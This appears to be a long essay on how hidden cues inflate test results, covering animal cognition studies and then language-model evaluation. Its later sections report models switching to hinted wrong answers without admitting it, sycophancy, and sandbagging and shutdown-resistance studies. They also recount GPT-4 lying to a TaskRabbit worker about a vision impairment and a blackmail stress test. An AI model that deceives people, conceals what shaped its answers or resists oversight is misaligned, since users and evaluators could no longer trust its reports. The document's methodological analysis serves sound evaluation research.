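Each dog had 20 trials. In the three groups with pointing, the dogs followed the gesture more often than chance, and the owners' beliefs made no significant difference. In the group without pointing, the dogs chose at random, though each sat in front of an owner who thought she knew the answer.

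The owners seem to have believed what they heard. Those in the third group underestimated how well their dogs had done, as one would expect if they counted following the gesture as a mistake. Strong cues from the owners could have moved the scores either way, because only three dogs in each pointing group beat chance individually. But with 17 or 18 dogs in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. The dogs also got food whichever pot they chose, so they lost nothing by ignoring their owners.

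Only the dogs with blindfolded owners followed the pointing less in the second ten trials than in the first. Schmidjell and colleagues suggest that these dogs lost motivation because their owners encouraged them less, or that the owners' odd behaviour made them uncomfortable. A comparison between blind and informed owners can therefore show a difference even when no owner is signalling the answer.

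In a second experiment, with 31 other dogs, the owners had to stay in their chairs but could point, speak and push. This time they did affect the dogs' choices. When the experimenter did not point, 10 of 16 dogs followed their owners significantly more often than chance. When she had pointed at the other pot first, only 2 of 15 did, and the group as a whole did not differ significantly from chance.

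These results are compatible with Lit's. The owners who had no effect sat still behind their dogs for a few seconds, under instructions not to interfere. A handler walks beside his dog for minutes, chooses where to take it and decides when to leave. He can linger at a place he finds suspicious and believe he is being thorough. Schmidjell's dogs could follow the pointing instead of their owners, while Lit's dogs in the church had no target scent to follow instead of their handlers. Owners also could not create a false result by misreading their dogs, because a dog putting its nose in a flowerpot needs little interpretation.

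A handler who believes that drugs are present can cue the dog, even if the belief is wrong. Ensminger and Papet criticise an Iowa court for reasoning that a handler could not have cued his dog to a boot containing drugs unless he had known they were there, when he needed only to suspect it. Officers at the roadside normally do suspect something. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Washington state, told NPR that when the dogs come out, they alert "about 99 percent of the time", because the officers already know what is in the car. A team that passes a blind certification test has shown that it can search without help from the handler's suspicions, but it may still rely on them during a traffic stop. Even finding no drugs in the car would not prove the alert wrong, since their smell can remain after someone has removed them.

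## Animals tested by machines with no person present

Rosenthal's advice to take the experimenter out of the interaction is easier to follow with many other animals than with police dogs. Samhita and Gross (2013), in *The “Clever Hans Phenomenon” revisited*, credit the German zoologist Otto Koehler as the first to insist that experimenters avoid all face-to-face contact with animals. In the first half of the twentieth century, Koehler studied how well various birds could judge numbers, and he filmed them so that he did not have to stand in front of them.

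Samhita and Gross apply the rule strictly, doubting the value of many experiments with Grey parrots, dogs and dolphins because a person faced the animal. This goes too far, since a person who does not know the answer cannot reveal it. Their main example, a study of elephants, is more convincing. Most animals find it easier to tell one piece of food from five than four from five, because their accuracy depends on the ratio between the amounts (Weber's law). In 2009 Irie-Sugimoto and colleagues reported that elephants were an exception. In a later version of the experiment, neither the experimenter nor the elephant's keeper knew where the food was or how much there was, and the elephants' accuracy did depend on the ratio.

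The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but cueing would explain the first result well. A keeper who knows which container holds more food knows it equally well when the amounts are close, so his cues need not weaken as the task gets harder.

### From one-way screens to touchscreens

In the 1930s the American psychologist Harry Harlow helped develop the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, which hid the experimenter from the animal while he set up each trial and while it chose, though he could still see the animal. Beran writes that the wish to prevent cueing partly inspired both this apparatus and the later use of computers.

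In Beran's first project as a graduate student, chimpanzees learned to match numerals to dots. A numeral appeared on a computer screen, and the chimpanzee collected dots one at a time until it thought it had enough. This task was as open to cueing as Clever Hans's tapping. Beran kept the animals interested and handed out treats, and the first thing he learned was never to look at the screen while they were working. He knew the result only from the sound the computer played afterwards, as in the later tests of Sherman's vocabulary.

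Later systems dispense food automatically. The marmosets in *Sex Differences in Cognitive Flexibility and Resting Brain Networks in Middle-Aged Marmosets* worked at a touchscreen with a steel tube in the middle, through which a pump delivered banana milkshake. In a fully automated test, a program picks the items at random, records each response and releases the food. It replaces both the tester and the scorer, who might otherwise favour a particular animal.

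In a simpler arrangement, a person stays nearby but cannot see the question. *Measuring Discrimination Abilities of Monk Parakeets Between Discreet and Continuous Quantities* (Barbay, Jaña Ubal and Sepulveda Álvarez, 2022) adapted an experiment in which Al Aïn and colleagues offered three Grey parrots a choice between two amounts of food. The Greys usually took the larger amount, but the experimenter standing behind them knew which it was. Al Aïn's group relied on an earlier finding that these birds could not use a person's gaze. Barbay and colleagues showed the amounts on a tablet that only the bird could see, and the tablet told the experimenter afterwards whether the bird had chosen correctly.

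Two monk parakeets gave results similar to the Greys', though on a slightly different task. The Greys ate whatever they chose, so they had an obvious reason to prefer five seeds to two, whereas the parakeets' reward did not depend on the size of the amount they picked.

### Experimenters who try not to react

Beran wrote his 2012 article after reviewing another paper that had not controlled for cueing. He complained that too many such papers were passing peer review. Some authors say the experimenter looked straight ahead and gave the animal no feedback. Beran replies that experimenters cannot know this about themselves, which was the lesson of Clever Hans. Others say that researchers test children the same way, but he points out that children can pick up cues too.

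He gives no count of the flawed papers, so this is one reviewer's impression. But he has good reason to worry, because many studies of animal cognition use only a few animals and other laboratories seldom repeat them, so a mistaken first report may stand for years. He asks researchers to at least run some trials in which cueing is impossible and see whether the animal does as well. Better still, one person can prepare the trials without seeing the responses, while another watches the animal without knowing the right answers.

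Careful researchers still rely on the assurance that Beran rejected. Carvajal and Krupenye (2025), in *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, tested whether Kanzi, the bonobo who responded to spoken English, could keep track of two hidden people. Kanzi, then 42, sat alone behind a mesh. Two caregivers he knew each greeted him and stepped behind one of three tall barriers, leaving the third empty. An experimenter showed him a photograph of one caregiver for five seconds, put it away and asked where that caregiver was. Kanzi answered by pointing, and if he was right, the caregiver gave him food.

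Kanzi was right in 35 of 60 trials, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. In a second experiment, after the caregivers had hidden, the experimenter slid the barriers sideways and the caregivers moved along behind them. One barrier ended up where another had been, so Kanzi could not succeed by pointing to where he had last seen the person. He was right in 33 of 60 trials.

In a third experiment, with two barriers, a curtain hid the caregivers as they took their places, and Kanzi could tell them apart only by their voices. He was right 41 times out of 60, when guessing would average 30. Carvajal and Krupenye then repeated the first two experiments with a key and a spoon instead of people. Kanzi scored 25 out of 60 when the barriers stayed still, which was not clearly better than guessing, and 31 out of 60 when they moved.

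The scoring was well protected against bias. A second scorer, who knew neither the research question nor the right answers, watched silent two- to three-second clips showing only Kanzi's pointing. This scorer almost always agreed with the experimenter. However, when Kanzi pointed vaguely, the experimenter asked "Which one?" until he moved his hand to a clearer position. The experimenter could see where everyone had hidden, and could have accepted a vague point sooner when it was in the right direction.

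The protection against cueing was weaker. While Kanzi chose, the experimenter stayed still and looked forward with a neutral expression. If Kanzi had picked up a cue in 22 or 23 of the first 60 trials and guessed in the rest, he would have scored about 35. The hidden caregivers could also have cued him, because they could hear which name was called and the right one might have shifted her feet.

Some of Kanzi's failures suggest he was not getting much help. In the voice experiment, he found one caregiver in 25 of 30 trials but the other in only 16 of 30, which is about chance. When the key and spoon stayed where they were, he found the key in 17 of 30 trials and the spoon in eight. The experimenter knew all the locations, so strong cues should have helped him with both people and both objects. The evidence against cueing is weaker in the first two experiments, because he did about equally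 well with both caregivers. An experimenter who had not seen or heard the caregivers hide could have asked the same question, since she needed to know only the name.

### Whether animals need company

Carvajal and Krupenye could hardly have replaced everyone with a machine, because Kanzi's task was to find people he knew. Pepperberg argues more generally for having people present, because she thinks social animals answer better in company. She also argues that an animal able to communicate can show abilities that a choice between two buttons would not reveal.

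Pepperberg's best evidence concerns teaching. Early attempts to teach birds speech by rewarding them with food had little success, whereas Todt's parrots usually picked up new phrases from people within a week. But Pepperberg stresses that the methods differed in more than whether the birds had company. A bird rewarded with the same food for every word has little chance to learn what each word means. Even if parrots need people to teach them, they may not need people present during a test.

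Lin, Muramatsu and Yamamoto (2024), in *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees*, recorded six chimpanzees doing three number tasks on touchscreens over six years. When more experimenters were present, the chimpanzees did better on the hardest task but worse on the easiest. The improvement seems to support Pepperberg, though experimenters who could see the screen might also have been giving cues. Cueing would not explain why they did worse on the easiest task.

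Strangers seem to matter less to chimpanzees. *Chimpanzees’ working memory is not affected by the presence and activity* reports that zoo visitors had no effect on the working memory of apes tested in front of them. It also cites a study by Huskisson and colleagues in which Japanese macaques became faster but less accurate as the crowd grew. Human company can therefore improve performance, worsen it or make no difference, depending on the animal, the task and the people.

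Animals may also lose interest when nobody is there, as Sherman and Austin did, but monkeys often like computer tasks. Barbay and colleagues cite the psychologist David Washburn, who reported that monkeys given a choice between free food pellets and pellets they had to earn on the computer preferred to earn them. Boredom is therefore a poor general argument against automation, although it may be a good argument against automating tests of a particular animal.

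Animals can be tested without people present while staying with their own kind. *Studying primate cognition in a social setting to improve validity and welfare* describes how early researchers usually separated primates from their companions for testing. Isolation can affect the results, since *Rapid, automated, and experimenter-free touchscreen testing reveals reciprocal interactions between cognitive flexibility* cites evidence that it can impair rats' thinking. Electronic tags now make isolation unnecessary. *Influences of demographic, seasonal, and social factors on automated touchscreen computer use* explains that a computer can recognise each tagged monkey in a group, give it its own task and keep its results separate.

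When an animal needs a person present, Beran's work with the chimpanzees suggests a simple compromise. He sat with them, encouraged them and fed them without seeing the screen. Pepperberg's argument supports keeping someone in the room, but not letting that person know the answer.

### What blinding cannot exclude

A machine can remove every human cue and still give a misleading result, because an animal may find the right answer from something in the test itself, such as the order of the trials. Al Aïn and colleagues never put the larger amount on the same side more than twice in a row. Researchers often use such limits to stop an animal from doing well simply because it prefers one side.

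But the limit creates a pattern. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to choose the side, but always switches after two trials in a row on the same side. In the long run, the rule makes him switch on a third of the trials and the coin makes him switch on another third. A parrot that ignored the food and always chose the side opposite the last correct one would therefore be right two-thirds of the time. If the experimenter let the coin decide every trial, the parrot would be right only half the time. He can also check the results for this strategy, because the parrot would fail every time the correct side stayed the same.

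Smells and sounds can also reveal the answer. A food dispenser might click as it loads, before the animal has chosen, or only one of two containers might smell of food. Schmidjell and colleagues avoided the smell problem by putting food in both flowerpots. Kanzi might have smelled or heard which caregiver was behind which barrier. Neither cue could have helped him with a key and a spoon, but the evidence that he could keep track of both objects is weaker.

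An animal can also learn the answers during the test. Carvajal and Krupenye rewarded Kanzi for correct choices, so he could have improved through practice. They checked and found no sign that his scores rose over the trials.

They also checked whether several simple rules could explain Kanzi's choices. He might have tracked only one caregiver at a time and, when asked for the other, guessed between the other two barriers. All his errors would then have been at the empty barrier, but only 7 of his 25 errors in the first experiment were there. He usually pointed to the wrong person instead, so he might have remembered which barriers had someone behind them but not who it was. He would then have been right about half the time when he avoided the empty barrier. Over the first two experiments he was right in 68 of 104 such trials, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

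In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested whether Kanzi could follow a game of make-believe. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty pitcher into two empty cups, pretended to pour one cup back, and then asked, "Where's the juice?" According to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026), Kanzi chose the cup that still held the imaginary juice in 34 of 50 trials, and did about as well with imaginary grapes (31 of 45). When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice in 14 of 18 trials, so he probably did not think the empty cups were full.

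Bastos told Science Friday that the experimenter did not know the hypothesis, but the experimenter was still not blind, because someone who has just pretended to empty one cup knows where the juice is supposed to be. Bastos and Krupenye did prevent Kanzi from learning the answers, because on these trials he got no reward and heard only "OK, Kanzi" whatever he chose. They could also rule out that he simply picked the cup handled most recently. ScienceBlog's *The Bonobo Who Can Pretend* points out that this rule would have led him to the wrong cup, the one the experimenter had just pretended to empty.

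The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggested a different rule in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi had learned from real juice to point at cups with something in them. When two cups both looked empty, he might have picked the one that nobody had turned over, in case it held something he could not see. This rule would give the right answer in every pretend-juice trial without any imagination. Neither blinding the experimenter nor having a machine show Kanzi the same actions on a screen would reveal whether he was using this rule.

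A control trial could distinguish an ape that keeps track of the imaginary juice from one that follows Gómez's rule. The experimenter would pretend to fill the left cup, pour it back and fill it again, without touching the right cup. An ape keeping track of the juice should choose the left cup, but one following Gómez's rule should choose the right, because nobody has turned it over. Mixing these trials with the original ones would also catch an ape that picks whichever cup the experimenter handled last, since it would succeed on the new trials but fail on the original ones.

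An ape could still pass both kinds of trial by choosing a cup if the last pour was into it, not out of it. This rule is so similar to keeping track of the juice that more trials with cups might never distinguish the two. Michael Tomasello, a comparative psychologist at Duke University, told the Associated Press (in The Independent's *Can apes play pretend?*) that he would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour something himself. Bastos had hoped to study this next, but Kanzi died in March 2025.

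## Language models that find the answer in the question

Kanzi's choices alone could not show which rule he was following, and people who test language models have the same difficulty. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more text, such as the answer to a question. Developers compare models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. A model can score well by using the ability the benchmark was designed to test or by using some easier method.

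In a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI researchers should adopt the controls used in studies of animals and babies. She wrote up the talk as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The comparison came from the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, who pointed out that his field had spent years working out what another "alien intelligence", the human child, understands.

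Clever Hans is one of Mitchell's two main examples. The other began with a 2007 study in which babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill. One puppet pushed the climber up and another pushed it down, and the babies preferred the helper. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. A member of the 2007 team replied that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a repeat of the original experiment in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI researchers too rarely test each other's explanations like this, partly because their conferences dismiss such work as "incremental".

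Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, make a similar proposal but also warn against the opposite mistake of giving a subject too little credit. Controls on cues do not guard against this mistake. Dogs, for example, once seemed unable to track a hidden reward because the experimenter moved it inside a container and the dogs followed the container instead. Language models have done badly at sums with large numbers partly because they process digits in chunks.

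A model that receives only text cannot see a questioner's face. Apart from what it learned in training, it can get the answer only from its prompt, which includes the instructions, the test item and any earlier conversation. Cues are easier to study than they were with Hans because a researcher can save the whole prompt, change one sentence and rerun the same model, which has no memory of the first attempt.

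### Suggested answers and stated opinions

Marbe had Basso's keeper think of wrong answers to see whether the chimpanzee would choose them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test with written hints on 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each model answered 498 four-option multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted how often the model switched to that option. He used five kinds of hint, each in 5,976 runs, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the written working acknowledged relying on the hint.

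| What the added text claimed | Switches to the hinted wrong answer | Switches where the working acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 (54%) | 79% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 (47%) | 78% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 (34%) | 54% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 1,531 (26%) | 70% |
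| The model itself gave this answer earlier | 650 (11%) | 36% |

Without hints, the models were right about 80 per cent of the time. Even if the supposedly stolen answer had changed every wrong response, more than half of the switches it caused would still have been from a right answer to a wrong one.

How often models admit to using a hint depends on what counts as an admission. Young also used a method that relied mainly on searching the models' reasoning for certain phrases, so any mention of the professor's belief counted. By that method, the models acknowledged the professor in 97 per cent of the switches, compared with 54 per cent according to Claude Sonnet 4. A model can mention the professor and then give another reason for its choice.

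In a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 88 per cent of the models' working but only about 29 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 per cent of the working and none of the answers. A tester who reads only the answers would usually miss the hint's influence.

Young based his hints on a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who found that the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time. Young found that it did so 75 per cent of the time. He suggests that his hints were more explicit and his judge more lenient, and that the model may have changed since the earlier experiment. The gap is too large for either figure to serve as a general measure of the model's honesty.

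A careful tester would not tell a model that a professor favours option C, but people do mention their own opinions, and language models are prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with models from seven families. Simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led them to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. The problem seems to persist in newer models. According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model in its comparison gave users more points for their position than against it, and sycophancy has not changed significantly since 2024.

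Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, and a professor's opinion is reasonable evidence about her own subject. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore labels each user's claim for validity, so that a grader can tell whether the model was right to agree or should have corrected the claim. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model gives up a right answer under pressure, from "progressive" sycophancy, in which it gives up a wrong one.

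*Don't Blame The Preferences* focuses on the regressive kind, which leaves the user with a worse answer. The progressive kind is the greater danger for someone measuring a model's ability, because a correct hint makes the model look more capable than it is. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models reached up to 87 per cent accuracy when the prompt leaked the correct answer, but acknowledged the leak only 1 to 3 per cent of the time. When the hint was a suggestion that invited agreement, they reached up to 77 per cent accuracy and acknowledged the hint 17 to 47 per cent of the time.

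The Gardners kept Washoe's questioner from seeing the slides. The equivalent for a language model is for someone who has not seen the answers to write the prompt in advance, and for a program to insert each item without changing anything else. Fixing the wording early also prevents a less obvious leak. An evaluator who tries ten wordings on the test and keeps the one with the highest score has used the answers to choose it, even if no wording contains a hint. If the test must include users' opinions, the evaluator can make them favour each option equally often. A model that always agreed with the user would then score 25 per cent on four-choice items, the same as guessing.

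### A person who knows when the answer is right

Hans tapped until he saw the questioner's head move. A tester can give a language model the same kind of help by asking it to try again after each mistake and stopping when it gets the answer right. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that this accounts for some of the reasoning people attribute to language models. In his view, the model is only guessing, and a person who knows the right answer steers it there, perhaps without meaning to, so any credit for the result belongs to that person.

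A program that knows nothing can get a perfect score if the tester tells it when it is wrong and lets it try again. If it picks at random from four options, its first answer is right 25 per cent of the time. If it then picks only from the options the tester hasn't rejected, it finds the right answer within two attempts 50 per cent of the time, within three 75 per cent of the time, and within four every time. Even a program that forgot which options had been rejected would find the right one within four attempts 68 per cent of the time. The score for first answers, which was also the better measure of Alex's performance, stays at 25 per cent.

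A tester can reveal that an answer is wrong just by asking "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and, when asked "Are you sure?", corrects 30 per cent of its wrong answers and changes 20 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the tester asks after every answer, the model gains 12 right answers and loses 12, so its score stays at 60. If the tester asks only after wrong answers, the model gains 12 and loses none, so its score rises to 72.

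Kambhampati suggests asking three things about any result that depends on repeated prompting: whether a person or a program wrote the follow-up prompts, who decided that the final answer was correct, and whether the prompts added knowledge about the problem or only urged the model to try again. In an earlier version for Communications of the ACM, he directed the criticism at "chain of thought prompting". That term now usually refers to a model writing out its working, as in Young's experiment. The criticism does not apply if nobody responds to the working before the model answers.

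Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested how feedback affected GPT-4's performance on graph colouring. The task is to colour a set of linked points, using a limited number of colours, so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 problems on its first attempt. With feedback from a program that reliably checked its colourings, and up to 15 more attempts, it solved nearly 40.

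GPT-4 did about as well when the program reported only that the colouring was incorrect as when it listed every mistake. Stechly and colleagues then asked for 15 separate answers with no feedback, counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, and again got a score of 40. The improvement had come from more attempts and a checker that could identify a correct answer.

GPT-4's success also depended on the problem, though. If it had had a 16 per cent chance of solving every problem, it would have solved about 93 per cent of them given 15 independent attempts at each. Evidently it could solve some of the problems, but there were many it could not solve however often it tried.

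When GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings, its final answer was correct on one problem out of 100. It had produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the problems, but as the checker it never marked any of them as correct. The one correct final answer was the colouring it had produced when its attempts ran out. These results are for a model from 2023 and don't show how well current models colour graphs or check their work, but more guesses give any model more chances to produce a correct answer.

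Kambhampati accepts some uses of feedback. He recommends pairing a language model with a reliable checking program, because the model can suggest solutions and the program can reject bad ones. This is a sensible way to solve problems, provided that the credit goes to the pair. A test of the model alone should score its first answer. If the test needs a conversation, the person replying should not know the answer and should follow the same script whether the model is right or wrong.

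Using problems that nobody has solved gives further protection, because no tester can know the answer. This suits tasks like graph colouring, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. But because checking is easy, a tester who has never seen a solution can still lead the model to one by rejecting each bad attempt and asking for another. The evaluator should therefore either check only one final answer, or report the number of attempts and compare the result with the same number of independent attempts, as Stechly and colleagues did.

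### Cues in the wording of the items

In machine learning, "Clever Hans" usually means more than picking up cues from people who know the answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses it for any case in which a model relies on features that are irrelevant to the task but happen to go with the right answer. The survey's main example is a program that learns to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs by looking at the background. It does well when the background matches the type of bird, but fails when a landbird is in front of a lake.

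A blind tester would not prevent this, because the cue is in the photograph. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the program could learn to rely on the background even from a representative collection of pictures. The remedy is to change the pictures, for example by including more landbirds near water.

Multiple-choice questions fall between the two meanings. The person who wrote the options knew the answer, and may have made the right one more cautious or more detailed than the others. The cue comes from an informed person, as it did with Hans, but it is fixed in the text before the test begins, and nobody reacts to the model while it answers.

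Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for cues of this kind in 19 benchmarks on subjects such as law, moral judgement and spatial reasoning. They trained simple statistical classifiers on some of the items in each benchmark and tested them on the rest. The classifiers used the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a prompt, or measures such as its readability. They could not follow an argument, so if they predicted the answers, the items must have contained cues.

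Pacchiardi and colleagues measured the classifier's success with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy linearly so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. Kappa was above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and above 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning. For a question with two equally likely answers, kappas of 0.2 and 0.6 correspond to 60 and 80 per cent correct.

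They also looked for signs that language models used the same cues by comparing the accuracy of 44 models on items the classifiers had got right and items the classifiers had got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items the classifiers had got right, but after correction for the number of comparisons, the p-values were between .06 and .09, above the usual .05 threshold.

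Those items might also have been easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt this because only some families of models showed the pattern. But several of the other families had only two models, tested on few benchmarks, so a difference could have gone unnoticed. The classifiers also had an advantage because they were trained on items from the same benchmark, with the answers included. A language model could use the same cues only if it had learned them in training or from examples in the prompt.

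### Tests with the question removed

A more direct check is to delete the question and show the model only the options, much as Savage-Rumbaugh's group switched off the keyboard to see whether Sherman and Austin could manage without it. If the options contain no cues, the score should fall to chance. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models that saw only the options scored higher, in 11 of 12 comparisons, than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers found no evidence that the models had memorised the items.

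In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83 per cent on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per item, and 39 per cent on MMLU, a widely used test with four. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten, it scored 41 per cent. These scores correspond to kappas of about 0.66, 0.19 and 0.34.

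MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, and its designers used a language model to write the extra wrong options. Chandak and colleagues think that options written by language models are easier to tell from the right answer. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. That is more than twice the chance rate, but it suggests that a model new to the test would get much less help from these cues. A model that can answer without the question may also still use the question when it has one.

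Throwing out every item that a model can answer without the question works less well than it sounds. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, and untrained models can infer less from its options. But Chandak's trained model scored 93 per cent on GoldenSwag from the options alone, compared with 87 per cent on HellaSwag. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* examines the same problem in legal exam questions. As its title suggests, a filter built with one model may miss items that another model can answer without the question.

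Filtering can also remove sound items. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a tool for finding flawed questions that has three models attempt each item from the options alone. It separates items with a genuine shortcut from the larger set that models can answer this way. When models also saw the question, they did much better on the larger set than on other items, but slightly worse on those with shortcuts. Some items in the larger set may therefore just be easy, and discarding them all would make the benchmark harder without making it fairer.

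Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the answer options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the correct one. They compared this method with multiple choice on mathematics problems where a program could verify the free-form answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with that program, their method scored at least 0.97 and multiple choice scored 0.26. Multiple choice scored low mainly because models often picked the right option for problems they could not solve without the options. However, their method relies on a grader that has seen the correct answer, which raises the question of blind grading.

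If a test must include answer options, the evaluator can withhold them until the model has finished reasoning. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with five ways of presenting the questions. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to the models' performance without options, as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options.

### The order of the options

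The position of the right answer can also be a cue. In *HANS, are you clever?*, Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2023) tested four early chat models on several benchmarks, moving the right option to first or last place. On a test of social understanding, Alpaca scored 48.2 per cent with the options in their original order. It gained 8.5 points when the right option always came first and lost 18.6 when it always came last. Llama 2, the best of the four models, gained 4.3 points with the right option first and lost 5.2 with it last.

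Newer models may be less sensitive to order. In a sixth condition of his experiment, Young added no text but moved a wrong option to first place. The models switched to it in only 186 runs, or about 3 per cent. Young's questions and measure differed from those of Ranaldi and Zanzotto, so the comparison is loose. The low rate also suggests that random changes of answer explain little of the switching that Young's written hints produced.

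Shuffling the answer options stops a model's preference for the first one from raising its score, although the preference remains. Tossing a coin to decide which side the correct choice goes on in each trial does the same for a parrot that favours one side. An evaluator can also present each item in several orders and give credit only if the model is right every time. Neither precaution helps if the cue is in an option's wording, because the wording moves with the option.

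An evaluator can introduce cues when converting a test for a machine. Mitchell's group studied puzzles in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People see colours, but the models received numbers, such as 8 for light blue. The numbers were meant to be arbitrary labels, but one model, Gemini, based a rule on their numerical properties, which a person looking at the colours could not have done.

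The researchers found such cases by asking for both the rule and the grid. When the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. Young's results are a reason to be careful with models' reports of their own reasoning, but here the researchers could check each stated rule against the grid that came with it, and the two almost always matched.

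## AI graders and auditors who do not know the expected result

A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but there is no key for whether a language model is "scheming", which AI safety researchers define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. Someone has to interpret what the model did, as Washoe's companions had to interpret the movements of her hands.

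In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argue that research on scheming repeats mistakes that ape-language researchers made in the 1970s. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible.

### Four complaints about research on scheming

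Their first complaint is that much of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. Researchers looking for misbehavior find a striking transcript and publish it, often in a blog post. Other people then repeat it without the caveats. One transcript cannot show how often a model behaves that way.

Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack an adequate control condition. In one experiment on sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and in the control condition they told it to answer correctly. The model gave more wrong answers in the first condition, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model simply following instructions would be expected to do the same.

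Another weakness is that researchers have not agreed on what counts as scheming. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish its work at all costs and also to shut itself down, then treat any wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a less menacing comparison, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavered just as often over dessert, the conflict between instructions could explain both results. They call the two cases "formally equivalent" but did not run the dessert test, and a model might respond to the two conflicts differently.

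Finally, they think researchers use words such as "pretending", "willing" and "understand" too freely. They prefer to compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

"Lessons from a Chimp" gives a one-sided history of the ape research. It says that researchers simply watched the chimpanzees and noted the most impressive feats, without considering what might happen by chance. That description fits the story of Washoe and the swan, which the paper cites, but not her blind slide test, which it leaves out. The anecdotes and the controlled tests came from the same project, and the weakness of the anecdotes did not make the tests worthless. Research on AI scheming may likewise include useful controlled tests alongside weak anecdotes.

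### How GPT-4 came to hire a human

The best-known anecdote comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's tests and risks. GPT-4 needed to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines, and asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

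Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and operated the website for it, because it could not browse. They believed the transcript was not public, so they could not tell what other hints GPT-4 had received. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) later described transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, the organisation that ran the test. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with a captcha-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown. When GPT-4 lost track of the task, they reminded it that it could not solve captchas but the worker could.

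Quanta Magazine had to correct its first account of how people had guided the model. Even the corrected version leaves something unexplained, because GPT-4 apparently made up the vision impairment itself. The magazine calls this a statistically likely excuse for someone called Mary Brown who cannot solve a captcha. That may be right, but from the worker's point of view the excuse was still a lie.

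A proper experiment would run the same task many times, with and without the false name, and with and without an instruction to be honest. Someone who did not know which instructions the model had received could then count the false statements in each run. Comparing the counts would show how much of the lying came from the false name, which a single transcript cannot show.

### Replies from the people criticised

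A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it, but argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential for measuring a propensity, meaning how likely a model is to misbehave without being told to. One demonstration may be enough to show a capability if the behaviour is too sophisticated to occur by accident. In red-teaming, where researchers try to make a safeguard fail, one failure disproves the claim that it always works.

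The distinction is useful, but it makes the wording of a result more important. Showing that a model can blackmail someone in a scenario designed to encourage blackmail does not show how often it would do so in an office. The same researcher objected that the blackmail study was prominently described as a stress test, whereas Summerfield and colleagues wrote that the team behind it "admit" this in supplementary material.

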